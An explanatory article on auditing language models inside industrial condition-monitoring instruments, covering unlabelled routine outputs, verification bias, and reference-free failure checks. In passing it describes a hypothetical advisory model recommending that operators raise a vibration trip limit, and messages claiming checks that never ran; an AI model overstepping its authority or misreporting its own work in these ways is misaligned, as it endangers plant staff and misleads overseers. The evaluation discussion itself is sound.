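# Evaluating language models in deployed industrial instruments when routine answers have no independent labels

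## What does a language model do inside an instrument, and why do its answers go unlabelled?

Industrial plants have long monitored their machines with fixed systems. Sensors measure vibration, temperature or pressure, software reduces the measurements to a few numbers, and an alarm goes off when one of them crosses a limit. Some of these systems now include a language model near the end of the chain. It turns the numbers into a sentence that an operator can act on, for example that a bearing shows early wear and should be checked the next time the machine stops. Here, "instrument" means any device or fixed monitoring system that measures a physical quantity and has a language model somewhere in its reporting chain.

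It is hard to measure how often such a model is wrong. Grading a model usually means comparing its answers with correct ones, and most of an instrument's messages have no correct answer on file. Nobody opens a machine because the screen reads "normal", so most of the output consists of routine answers, meaning outputs from normal running that no later inspection or event is certain to confirm or refute. These answers lack an independent label, which is a statement of the machine's true state obtained without relying on the model or the same sensor data.

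### From the sensor to the operator

In a hypothetical compressor monitor, an accelerometer on the bearing housing measures vibration thousands of times a second. Software converts the signal into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the housing vibrates at each frequency, and flags the reading if the energy at frequencies linked to bearing damage passes a limit. The language model then receives the flag, the trend over recent weeks, a note on whether the sensor is healthy and some maintenance history, and writes a message for the control room.

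The ISO standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007) describes a general form of this chain with six blocks. Data acquisition delivers digitised readings, and data manipulation computes features from them, such as the spectrum. State detection checks whether something is abnormal, health assessment diagnoses what is wrong, and prognostic assessment predicts how it will develop. Advisory generation then produces the recommendation. The standard requires every acquired reading to carry a time reference and a quality indicator such as "good", "bad" or "unknown". The quality indicator matters because a loose cable can look much like a fault. The standard does not cover how errors from calibration, noise or rounding spread from one block to the next, which an auditor would want to know.

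The evidence record for an answer is the set of stored readings, computed features, sensor-health flags and documents that the model receives. The model usually has no other information, so its answer can be wrong either because it misread a good record or because it correctly read a bad one. Someone who compares the answer with the record will catch the first kind of mistake but not the second.

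*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) collects recent examples of the jobs engineers give language models. StictionGPT converts readings from a control loop into pictures, which a vision-language model inspects for signs of a sticking valve. Other systems explain oscillations, or link an abnormal temperature to the faults that could cause it and the maintenance each fault would require. A model can also advise on control settings. In one experiment with a water tank, a language model did much better at tuning the controller than at running the tank directly.

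Some of these jobs are easier to check than others. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, interviewed analysts in the process industry of northern Sweden and ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest to automate: looking up past faults, detecting and naming a fault, estimating its severity, and finally both predicting a part's remaining life and recommending maintenance. Checking seems to get harder in roughly the same order. A second person can check the model's reading of a picture by looking at the picture, but someone has to inspect the part to check a named fault. Advice to replace a bearing at the next stop is nearly impossible to grade once the plant has followed it, because nobody will see how long the old bearing would have lasted.

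### Why the right answer is missing

The plainest reason is volume. In the workflow that Löwenmark and colleagues describe, the monitoring system stores far more recordings than people could examine, so analysts set limits for each component and look at what trips an alarm. Even then, fewer than 20% of alarms are informative. When an analyst does find significant damage, they write an annotation or a work order. A reading that trips no alarm leaves no comparable trace, and a missed fault among those readings looks exactly like a healthy machine. (Checking the truth only for some outputs, usually the alarms, is partial verification, and it biases any performance figure that rests on it.)

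Even when someone follows up, the maintenance record may not establish what was wrong with the machine. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) used a language model to label 16,316 maintenance records, under a rule that replacing a part does not establish what condition the part was in. The failure mode stayed unresolved in 3,441 records, or 21%. That figure slightly overstates the gap, because 465 of those records were preventive jobs that fell into the category only because of the order in which the software ran its checks. The logs also contain alarm notifications, lists of outstanding work and administrative closures, and an alarm can point to a symptom without establishing the condition of any component.

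Repairs also destroy evidence of the original fault. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a system for repairing data-centre machines, gives the example of a technician who reseats several components at once. When the machine recovers, it is hard to tell which component was at fault. The developers chose to predict the repair action instead of the root cause, and for evaluation they kept a "golden set" of recent repair histories filtered by experts. That is a sensible engineering choice, but knowing that an action fixed the machine does not establish which part was broken.

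Early repairs can also remove evidence about a model's accuracy. Suppose the hypothetical compressor monitor reports early wear and the crew replaces the bearing that weekend. The machine then runs well, but it would also have run well if the warning had been wrong, so nobody can tell whether the warning was correct without cutting open the old bearing. If the crew waits instead, the evidence arrives late and is ambiguous. Even if an overhaul in October finds a worn bearing, a February report that it was healthy may have been correct, because the wear may have started in May.

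Sometimes labels seem to exist, but their origin is a problem. Bassey, Bassey and Fakiyesi (2026), in *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field*, used daily well readings from 2007 to 2016 that the oil company Equinor released for an offshore field. The readings came with no fault log, so the researchers wrote rules to flag suspicious patterns, such as a well standing idle for two days or more. They kept a flagged event only if the field's development plan described a physical mechanism for it, which left 236 labelled events.

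Bassey and colleagues point out that this evaluation is circular. The rules use the same telemetry as the models, so a model that scores well has partly learned to reproduce the rules. They also ran a detector that did not use the labels, and it ranked event days above normal days with a ROC-AUC of 0.825 (the chance that it gives a random event day a higher score than a random normal one; guessing gives 0.5). But the detector used the same telemetry. They call the agreement convergent evidence rather than ground truth, which seems right, because a gauge that had drifted for a year could have skewed the results of both the rules and the detector.

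### The oracle problem, and a ranking of labels

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models were used in industrial plants. Every test of a program needs an oracle, which is something that decides whether the output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", but only someone who knows the rule about centuries can confirm it. That rule is easy to look up, but for most programs nobody has the right answers in advance. For a bearing in service there is no rule to look up, because the right answer depends on the condition of a part inside a running machine.

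Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as them, and sorted the oracles by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict. In their scheme, "LLM as a judge" names a mechanism but not a source of authority, since the judge may rely on a written specification, a person's criteria or only its training. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without any specification. That proportion can't be applied to instruments, because the review covers ordinary software testing and excludes tests of language models themselves. But asking where a verdict gets its authority is also useful for instruments, and it suggests a way to rank the kinds of label a plant might have from most to least independent.

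| Kind of label | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | Someone opens the machine or tests a sample in a laboratory, without having seen the model's answer | Rare, late and expensive |
| Staged fault | An engineer created the condition on purpose | May not resemble wear in service |
| Separate measurement | A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a particle counter in the oil | Has errors of its own |
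| Agreement between records | Operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance reports | One alarm may have prompted all of them |
| Single work order or annotation | A technician or analyst | Often gives the action taken, not the condition found |
| Rule on the same telemetry | Thresholds that an engineer chose | Circular |
| Opinion of a model on the same evidence record | The same model or another one | Inherits every fault in the record |

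This order reflects independence, not error rates, and Mughal and Bilal give the same warning about their own ordering. A hurried teardown can miss a crack that a good oil analysis would have caught. Staged faults also rank high only because of their independence. Bassey and colleagues note that most public datasets of machine faults come from test rigs, where faults are labelled because somebody induced them, and that results from such rigs often don't carry over to the field.

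Labels based on agreement between records may not be fully independent. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) counted a fault as real when two of three sources confirmed it. The sources were operator logs, maintenance records and fault codes from the programmable logic controller, the computer that runs the machine. Experts reviewed the unresolved cases. The paper describes the three sources as independent, but a fault code usually starts from a plant sensor, and an operator who sees the code will probably write it in the log, so two of the sources can reflect the same bad reading. To judge whether such a label is independent, an auditor would have to find out how the plant keeps its records.

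### A deployed system: IBM's Condition Insight Agent

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Condition Insight Agent, which is in real use. The agent works inside maintenance-management software, where a company keeps its work orders and equipment records. For each asset, such as a motor, it gives an overall condition (Normal, Needs Attention or Not Enough Data) with reasons and recommendations. It is not quite an instrument as defined above, because it reads periodic meter values and work orders, not live sensor signals. Its advice does not trigger any automatic action.

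The system gives the model little freedom. Ordinary code first builds a structured evidence packet, which the model receives instead of the raw time series. For a gauge, such as a temperature, the code computes the mean and standard deviation and marks readings too far from the mean. For a running total, such as operating hours, it examines the increments and marks resets, odd rates and long flat stretches. The packet also includes summaries of past work orders, alerts and a list of known failure modes for the equipment. The prompt tells the model to stay within the packet and gives the criteria for each condition category. A set of fixed rules applies the same criteria to assign its own category, and the software compares it with the model's. The IBM team uses the disagreements to find reasoning errors and refine the prompt.

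The team ran the system on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites. For a substantial portion of them, the system abstained, returning Not Enough Data when the evidence did not support a verdict. For the scores below, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) assessed the statements, and the condition categories were checked against the fixed rules.

| What the model received | Statements the judge found unsupported | Agreement with the fixed rules |
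|---|---|---|
| Raw maintenance data, simple prompt | 21.4% | 68% |
| Full evidence packet, simple prompt | 0.3% | 70% |
| Full evidence packet, prompt with the criteria | 0.8% | 91% |

Part of the fall from 21.4% to 0.3% may come from how unsupported statements are defined. A statement counts as unsupported if the structured packet holds no evidence for it, so a model that reads the raw data may make true statements that count as unsupported because the packet omits the evidence.

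None of these figures rests on an independent label. The 91% measures how well the model follows instructions, because the rules and the prompt contain the same criteria. The judge reads the same packet as the model. Suppose a temperature gauge has drifted and reads ten degrees low on an overheating motor. The packet shows an ordinary temperature, the model reports Normal, the rules give the same result, and the judge finds every statement supported. Nothing in the evaluation could catch the error. The closest thing to an outside check came from practitioners who overrode the system. According to O'Donncha and colleagues, they did so mainly because of local knowledge or pending operational changes. The paper gives no count of the overrides and reports no inspections or teardowns. The evaluation does establish the narrower but useful point that the model rarely makes things up when given a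 well-built packet.

### Counting right and wrong answers on the invented monitor

Suppose the model in the invented compressor monitor issues 10,000 messages a month, and a real fault is present for 20 of them. The crew opens the bearings only at overhaul. A separate hard-wired trip, with its own vibration switch, stops the machine if vibration becomes dangerous, so a wrong message does not by itself wreck the compressor. The model affects whether the crew gets any warning before then and how often they investigate false alarms. The trip also supplies an occasional independent label, but only for faults severe enough to set it off, so a month without a trip is no evidence against early wear.

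Suppose that the model reports a fault in 116 of the messages, and that 16 of those reports are right.

| | Fault present (20) | No fault (9,980) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a fault (116) | 16 true alarms | 100 false alarms |
| Model reports normal (9,884) | 4 missed faults | 9,880 correct all-clears |

Prevalence is the share of cases in which a fault is actually present. In the invented monitor example, it is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. In *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, about 27% of the test cases were positive. Prevalence depends heavily on what counts as a case. The example counts messages and treats the 20 as separate faults to keep the arithmetic simple, but 20 messages about one failing bearing would be much weaker evidence.

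Sensitivity, the share of real faults that the model reports, is 80% (16 of 20). Specificity, the share of fault-free cases that it correctly reports as normal, is about 99% (9,880 of 9,980). Even so, only 16 of the 116 alarms are true, about one in seven. That figure is plausible for a monitoring system, given the share of informative alarms that Löwenmark and colleagues report, though the two are only roughly comparable because an uninformative alarm need not be a false one.

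A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it gives faults a 70% probability, about 70% of them should turn out to be real. If the invented monitor had given each of its 116 alarms a 70% probability, about 81 should have been real. Only 16 were, so the monitor would have been badly overconfident, and an operator who trusted the percentage would have sent out the crew far too often.

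This arithmetic needs the columns of the table, which nobody has at a real plant. The message log gives only the row totals, 116 and 9,884. Splitting the 116 alarms into true and false would take 116 inspections, and the four missed faults are among the 9,884 messages that nobody had a reason to check.

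## What does accuracy show, and what does it leave out?

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The invented compressor monitor gets 9,896 of its 10,000 messages right, so its accuracy is 98.96%. A program that ignored the sensors and printed "normal" every time would be wrong only for the 20 messages where a fault is present, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99.8%.

Suppose engineers improve the invented monitor so that it finds 18 of the 20 faults instead of 16, and still raises 100 false alarms. Its sensitivity is now 90% and its specificity is still about 99%. The number of missed faults has halved, but accuracy has risen by only 0.02 percentage points.

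| | Faults found (of 20) | False alarms | Accuracy | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always prints "normal" | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | (no alarms) |
| Invented monitor, original | 16 | 100 | 98.96% | 14% |
| Invented monitor, improved | 18 | 100 | 98.98% | 15% |

Fault-free messages outnumber the others by 499 to 1, so accuracy mostly measures how the model treats healthy machines. The same imbalance explains why so few alarms are real. The improved monitor catches 90% of a very small group and wrongly flags 1% of a very large one:

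share of alarms that are real = (0.90 × 0.002) / (0.90 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 15%

Finding more faults would do little to raise the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor found all 20 faults but still raised 100 false alarms, only 20 of its 120 alarms would be real, or 17%. Cutting the false alarms from 100 to 10 would help far more, because 18 of 28 alarms would then be real, or 64%.

### Checking only the alarms

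Suppose the crew opens the bearing after each of the improved monitor's 118 alarms and finds 18 faults, but doesn't inspect it after "normal" messages. They know what share of the alarms is real, but not the monitor's sensitivity, which also depends on the number of faults among the 9,882 "normal" messages. The same inspection records are consistent with a sensitivity of 90% if the monitor missed 2 faults (18 of 20 found) and 47% if it missed 20 (18 of 38 found).

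Calculating from the opened machines alone would be worse. Every machine the crew opened had set off an alarm, whether it was faulty or healthy, so sensitivity would come out at 100% and specificity at zero.

This partial verification bias arises in medical research whenever doctors send only patients with a positive test for a biopsy. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased as long as the test result alone decides who gets checked. So the 15% figure would be unbiased if the crew treats all alarms alike. If they skip alarms that a mechanic thinks are silly, that figure becomes biased too.

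The usual correction comes from Begg and Greenes, who published it in 1983. It uses the checked cases to estimate what the unchecked ones would have shown, separately for alarms and for "normal" answers:

- faults among alarms = all alarms × (faults found in checked alarms / checked alarms)
- faults among "normal" answers = all "normal" answers × (faults found in checked "normal" answers / checked "normal" answers)
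- corrected sensitivity = faults among alarms / (faults among alarms + faults among "normal" answers)

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. To account for patients who had no biopsy, the correction scales the 50 up to about 67 and the 5 up to 50, which lowers sensitivity to 57%. In a real study of breast-cancer diagnosis, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the same method lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

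The method assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the choice of which ones to check does not depend on their true condition. De Groot and colleagues note that this assumption cannot be tested with the data at hand. In a plant it will often be false. A mechanic who opens a compressor despite a "normal" message probably does so because the machine sounded wrong, and such machines will have more faults than others with the same message. The correction would then overestimate the number of missed faults and make the model look worse than it is.

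If the crew checks no "normal" answers at all, the second line becomes zero divided by zero, and the correction cannot be calculated. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore repeat the advice to check a random share of the negatives. In their own prostate-cancer data, 220 men with negative results on all three screening tests had no biopsy. One other man with three negative results had a biopsy because software had flagged his scan, and the method uses his result alone to estimate how many of the other 220 had cancer.

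When missed faults are rare, a small number of checks gives an unreliable estimate of sensitivity. In Cronin and Vickers's example, corrected sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if the biopsies of patients with normal scans reveal one cancer instead of two. The estimate can vary much more for the invented monitor. Suppose the crew inspects the machine after 200 randomly chosen "normal" messages. If they find no fault, corrected sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, the estimated number of missed faults is about 49, and corrected sensitivity is 27%. Because a single fault can change the result this much, an auditor has to plan the sampling of live outputs carefully.

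### Which mistakes, and in which conditions

Even if the plant could obtain the true accuracy, that figure would count a false alarm and a missed fault as equal errors. Compared with the program that always prints "normal", the improved invented monitor prevents 18 missed faults but raises 100 false alarms. It is worth having if a missed fault costs more than about six false alarms. That seems likely for a compressor, where a false alarm leads to a visit and a missed fault can lead to an unplanned stop, yet the program that always prints "normal" has the higher accuracy.

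Average accuracy can hide a large change in the kinds of errors that models make. Kim (2026) reports an extreme case in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*. Seven language models diagnosed vibration recordings from bearings that a laboratory had run until they failed. When Kim gave the models a summary with more detail about bearing faults, their average accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 51.4%. But the share of healthy recordings that they called faulty rose from 26% to 88%, and the share of faulty recordings that they called healthy fell from 48% to under 1%. The recordings came from only 11 bearings and Kim did this analysis after the fact, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

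Kim's main experiment used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, to test whether a language model improves on a diagnostic tool when the model makes the final diagnosis. The tool, which Kim calls the specialist, was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, fitted to other runs of the same simulation. The test had 150 runs, 25 from normal operation and 25 from each of five faults. Each of the seven models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, first diagnosed a run from a numerical summary. It then received the identical prompt again, so that Kim could measure how often answers change without new information. A third prompt added the specialist's diagnosis. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

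| | Accuracy on all runs | Normal runs right | Fault runs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.7% | 95% | 59% |
| Language models shown the specialist's diagnosis (average) | 77.4% | 90% | 75% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% | 44% | 91% |

The specialist's diagnosis helped the models, but the combination still did 5.9 points worse than the specialist alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). Choosing the right answer whenever either the model or the specialist had it would have scored 92.8%. The models mostly failed by not using the specialist's correct diagnoses. The final answer stayed wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where the specialist was right and the model had been wrong. It became wrong in only 15 of the 99 cases where the model had been right and the specialist wrong. Telling the models to weigh both diagnoses against the evidence reduced the cases where a right answer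 became wrong from 15 to 6, but raised the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong from 140 to 161. Kim rightly concludes that a plant should compare such a system with its strongest component, not only with the language model alone, though few builders of plant assistants seem to do this.

The specialist looks less impressive on the normal runs in the table, where it called 14 of the 25 faulty. One run in six was normal in this test, whereas 499 in 500 messages are fault-free in the invented monitor. If the rates in the table carried over to a plant that nearly always runs normally, the specialist would be right about 44% of the time and the unaided models about 95%, so the ranking would reverse. Kim warns against reading these rates as the alarm frequency of a real plant, and 25 normal runs leave a wide margin (36% to 76% for the specialist's false alarms). The selection rules also required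 a specialist that made enough mistakes to study. Even so, the ranking clearly depends on the mix of cases, and no plant has equal numbers of every fault, as the benchmark does.

Errors can also cluster. Of the specialist's 25 mistakes, 14 were on normal runs, 10 were on one fault and one was on another. It got the first of these faults wrong in 10 of 25 runs and made no mistakes on three other faults. Suppose that 50 of the invented monitor's 10,000 messages come from start-ups and that the model gets half of those wrong. The 25 extra errors would lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, a drop nobody would notice, although operators may need the monitor most during start-up.

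### Right answers for poor reasons

Two of the models in the Tennessee Eastman test had nearly the same final accuracy, but the scores alone don't show how differently they used the specialist's diagnosis. With the diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.3%. Without it, Sonnet 5 scored only about 53%, while Opus 5.5 still scored 83.3%. Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of the specialist's 58 corrections, but it also abandoned 9 of its 12 correct answers in cases where the specialist was wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted none of its 15 possible corrections and kept all 15 of its own correct answers. If the specialist got worse, perhaps because somebody replaced a sensor, Sonnet 5's accuracy would probably fall too, while Opus 5.5's might hardly change. Opus 5.5 would presumably also ignore a better specialist.

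Accuracy also doesn't show how easily a misleading hint can change a correct answer. Kim tested this with recordings of deliberately damaged bearings from Case Western Reserve University. Each model read two versions of the evidence. One was a general summary of the vibration, and the other added the frequencies at which each kind of damage should appear. Kim kept only the cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both versions, so accuracy on them was 100% either way. Kim then added a false hint that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a different condition. With the general summary, the hint overturned 34% of the correct diagnoses on average, after allowing for answers that change when the same question is simply repeated. With the added frequencies, it overturned 9.5%. There were only 14 to 36 cases per model, but the difference matters for an instrument whose evidence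 record includes maintenance notes, because those notes often mention what someone suspects is wrong.

A model can be right for other poor reasons. If it relies on the phrasing of its instructions, for instance, it may lose accuracy when an auditor rewords the rules without changing their meaning.

### Readings that should have gone unanswered

Suppose the accelerometer cable on the invented monitor comes loose for a day, and the model writes "normal" 300 times from a dead signal. If the bearing happens to be healthy, all 300 messages count as correct. A more careful model would have abstained, but plain accuracy does not count abstentions as correct.

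*InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes this kind of failure. In its 2,922 tasks, drawn from real industrial monitoring images, a model has to find the right gauge, such as a pressure dial, oil-level gauge or digital display, and report its value and unit. Some tasks have no answer because something covers the pointer or glare hides the scale, so the model should abstain. The scoring therefore separates coverage (how many tasks the model answers) from selective risk (how often its answers are wrong), and it counts answers to unanswerable tasks as overconfidence.

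The best of 24 models got both value and unit right in 25.7% of cases. This figure comes from the best of five runs, so a single reading in service would probably be no more accurate. Most models did much better on units than on values, and a model can often copy the unit from the text on the dial without measuring anything. For oil-level gauges, many outputs were letters or words such as "STOP", apparently picked up from signs or labels in the image. The benchmark also uses an F1 score to measure whether a model's confidence matches its performance. The best result was 51.8%, where 100% would be perfect. Some models gave confident readings when the evidence was ambiguous or missing.

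Shen and colleagues also labelled what made each image difficult. Combinations of problems accounted for 37.1% of the value errors, an awkward camera angle for 20.7% and partial obstruction for 18.3%. An overall score doesn't show this pattern, which a plant could act on by moving the camera.

This case is closer to an inspection robot that photographs old dials than to the invented monitor, whose model receives numbers. The benchmark also used still images and general-purpose models not specially trained for measurement. Moving gauges don't seem any easier to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on videos of circular, linear and Vernier gauges, and judged the models too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

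Other figures are far higher. Google DeepMind (2026) presents instrument reading as a strength of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which the robot maker Boston Dynamics uses with its inspection robot Spot. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a post on a company blog, reports a success rate of 86% for the model, or 93% when it can zoom in and run code to work out the scale, compared with 23% for its predecessor. These are second-hand figures for a vendor's own product, and they don't contradict the 25.7%, because the images, the models and probably the scoring were different. To find out how well a model reads its gauges, a plant will have to test the model on those gauges, including some that nobody could read.

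### A correct diagnosis and a bad recommendation

A model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something nobody should do. Suppose the invented monitor correctly reports early bearing wear, then advises the operator to raise the vibration trip limit so that the compressor can run until the weekend. A grader who checks only the diagnosis would give this message full marks.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes grading the recommended action separately. The evaluator first turns the advice into an action record with eight parts: the action and its parameters, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks already made, the authority the plant has given the model, the model's confidence, how to reverse the action, and the information a later reviewer would need. Software then tests the record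 against a plant profile, a set of files in which engineers have described the plant's equipment, hazards and procedures.

| Step | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete, and does it fit the profile? | Failure disqualifies |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, current and consistent with the state of the plant? | Failure disqualifies |
| T2 | Does the record deal with the hazard that matters, or hand the decision upward? | Failure disqualifies |
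| T3 | Do the model's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action? | Failure disqualifies |
| T4 | Do rules or a simulation predict unacceptable physical consequences within a set time? | Failure disqualifies |
| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other acceptable ones? | Ranking only |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Audit only |

The first five checks are non-compensatory, so a record that fails any of them gets no overall score and is not ranked, however well it does on the others. Records that pass all five receive a weighted average, with the largest weight (30%) on physical consequences. The invented monitor's advice about the trip would probably fail at T3, because a purely advisory model may explain, suggest checks and call for help, but may not instruct anyone to change the plant directly. An ordinary average could have hidden that failure because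 the monitor's diagnosis was excellent.

The scheme can also pass a message whose diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. If the evidence is poor and the model asks the operator to verify the reading, hold the current state or escalate to someone with more authority, it may have done what the profile requires. One published case, set in a distillation column, requires escalation because the model has no authority to act.

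So far ADMITBench is a proposal with working software. The two existing profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, come from the same project, and there is no separate set of unseen cases. Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model, and they state that a pass is neither a safety certificate nor permission to deploy. The verdict depends on the quality of the profile, and a gauge that has drifted but still carries a "good" flag could get through T1. A model that escalated everything might also pass the first five checks very often, and only the usefulness ranking would reveal the problem. The pass rate alone could therefore overstate how useful the model is, much as accuracy does for the program that always prints "normal". A comparison with conservative baselines, which Misra and colleagues list among their next steps, would be valuable.

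### Why accuracy is still necessary

A defender of accuracy can reply that most of these complaints are about using a single number, not about comparing answers with the truth. Kim could see the false alarms on healthy bearings and the one fault that the specialist kept getting wrong only because every case had a correct label. ADMITBench's checks can establish that the model is allowed to recommend an inspection, but establishing that the bearing is worn still requires a correct label.

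That reply seems right, so an auditor should ask for the four counts (true alarms, false alarms, missed faults and correct all-clears), which are more useful than their summary. They are especially useful with separate counts for start-up and other unusual states and for cases where the model abstained. The auditor should compare them with the same counts for the plant's existing alarm rules and for a program that always prints "normal". The labels must be independent, and some must come from machines that the model called healthy. Such a sample is expensive, but a model that does badly on it has failed, even if its explanations sound sensible and it stays strictly within its authority.

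## Which failures can be recognised without knowing the right answer?

Independent labels are expensive, so an auditor will have them for only a small share of messages, but some errors can be recognised without them. If the invented compressor monitor reports a vibration of 7.2 mm/s and its evidence record contains 2.7 mm/s, the message is wrong whatever the state of the bearing. This is a reference-free failure, an error that someone can recognise from the output, its evidence record and fixed rules without knowing the correct answer. Software can check all 10,000 messages a month for such failures at almost no cost.

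The remaining failures are plausible errors, wrong answers that break no rule and agree with their evidence record, so only outside information reveals them.

The table sorts failures that can be recognised without a reference answer into seven classes, with examples from the invented monitor. The grouping combines ideas from several papers, none of which uses all seven classes. Some failures fit more than one class.

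| Failure | Rule | Data needed | Example | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The message parses, and each field has a permitted form | The output and its schema | The condition field reads "probably fine" | A well-formed wrong answer |
| Untraceable number | Each number matches the field it claims to report | The evidence record | 7.2 mm/s instead of 2.7 | A wrong number in the record |
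| Contradiction | Verdict, severity, score and advice fit a fixed table | The output and the score | The alarm flag is up, but the verdict is "normal" | Errors that agree with each other |
| Impossible units or physics | Values obey physical limits and known relations | Units and machine constants | A peak at 30 kHz from a sensor sampled 20,000 times a second, which can show nothing above 10 kHz | Possible but wrong values |
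| Firm verdict on bad data | No verdict unless the readings are recent, complete and undistorted | Timestamps and sensor-health flags | "Normal" while the cable is loose | Slow drift that raises no flag |
| Omission | Every required item appears, or the message explains its absence | A list of required items | The message leaves out a sensor warning | Anything missing from the list |
| Claimed check that never ran | Each claimed check has an entry in the software's log | The log | "Compared with the last overhaul", although nothing retrieved the old spectrum | A check on the wrong data |

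### Malformed and incomplete messages

A model's output can be correctly formatted and still be useless. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised operators' shift logs for the next crew. The model had to return JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. Someone starting a shift could have opened a summary that listed no events or pending tasks, even after an eventful shift.

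The engineers then checked whether each output field's value already existed in the input. More than half did, including timestamps, entry numbers, and the severity levels and descriptions that operators had entered. The other fields needed interpretation, such as deciding whether a problem was still active or finding follow-up tasks in a handover note. In the new design, ordinary code copies the existing values, and the model answers only specific questions that need interpretation. Code then attaches each answer to the original log entry by its entry number. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

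On 15 synthetic logs, this design raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures all occurred on logs where the operator had recorded no system conditions. The engineers changed the code to report what it had examined and that it had found nothing. After further fixes of this kind, the share reached 100%. Such statements matter for an omission rule because, without them, a reader can't tell whether an empty section means that nothing happened or that the software failed to fill it.

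In the hypothetical monitor, code would copy the vibration reading, its unit, the time, the sensor status and the alarm flag. The model would decide whether the pattern suggests bearing wear, how urgent it is and whether an old maintenance note is relevant. Copying these fields with code makes transcription errors nearly impossible, so a plant should probably do this before auditing the model for wrong numbers. But Microsoft gives no accuracy figure for the fields that need interpretation, where a wrong diagnosis would occur.

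Some omissions, such as a missing answer, are easy to catch. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied agents, language models that work through a task in steps and call software tools. Of 30 runs without planted faults, 11 failed, 7 of them because the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line check for a last step that is empty or contains only a tool call caught all 7, with no false alarms.

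A gap is harder to notice in an answer that looks complete. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two language models read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar array. Each model filled in 76 fields. A program then used some of those values to decide at which frequencies to shake the hardware less, to keep its response within a limit. This is document reading rather than live monitoring, but a wrong value could pass unnoticed into a physical test.

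Wu and colleagues asked the models to support each value with a verbatim quote, and used software to check the quotes against the records. When the researchers deleted one of the three shaking directions from an answer, the answer still passed the quote check because the quotes for the other two were genuine. Comparing the answer with either the measurement files or the second model's output revealed the omission. A rule for detecting omissions therefore needs a list of required items that doesn't come from the answer itself. For the invented monitor, the list might include the sensor status and any open work order on the same bearing.

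### Tracing every number to the record

The most detailed test of this kind involves a system much like the invented monitor, although the system was tested on public datasets and has not yet run in a workshop. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, trained a neural network to classify a milling cutter's wear as incipient, normal or severe from its vibration. Software combines the result with the network's confidence, the five signal features that influenced it most, their recent trends and an action code (continue, replace or review now) in an evidence record. The language model turns this record into a report, which must repeat the action code; the model cannot change it.

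A script then compares each report with its record. Every number must match its field, and every statement about the wear state, a trend or the effect of a feature must agree with the data. The report must also contain everything an operator needs to decide about replacement. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 reports by hand and agreed with the script each time, though a script that misjudged 3% of reports would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in a sample of that size.

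| How the report was made | Numbers all correct | Passed every check, including the action code |
|---|---|---|
| Model given only the wear state and confidence, short prompt | 345 of 552 | Not applicable |
| Model given the full record, short prompt | 126 of 552 | 0 of 552 |
| Model given the full record, detailed prompt | 550 of 552 | 550 of 552 |
| Fixed template, no language model | 552 of 552 | 552 of 552 |

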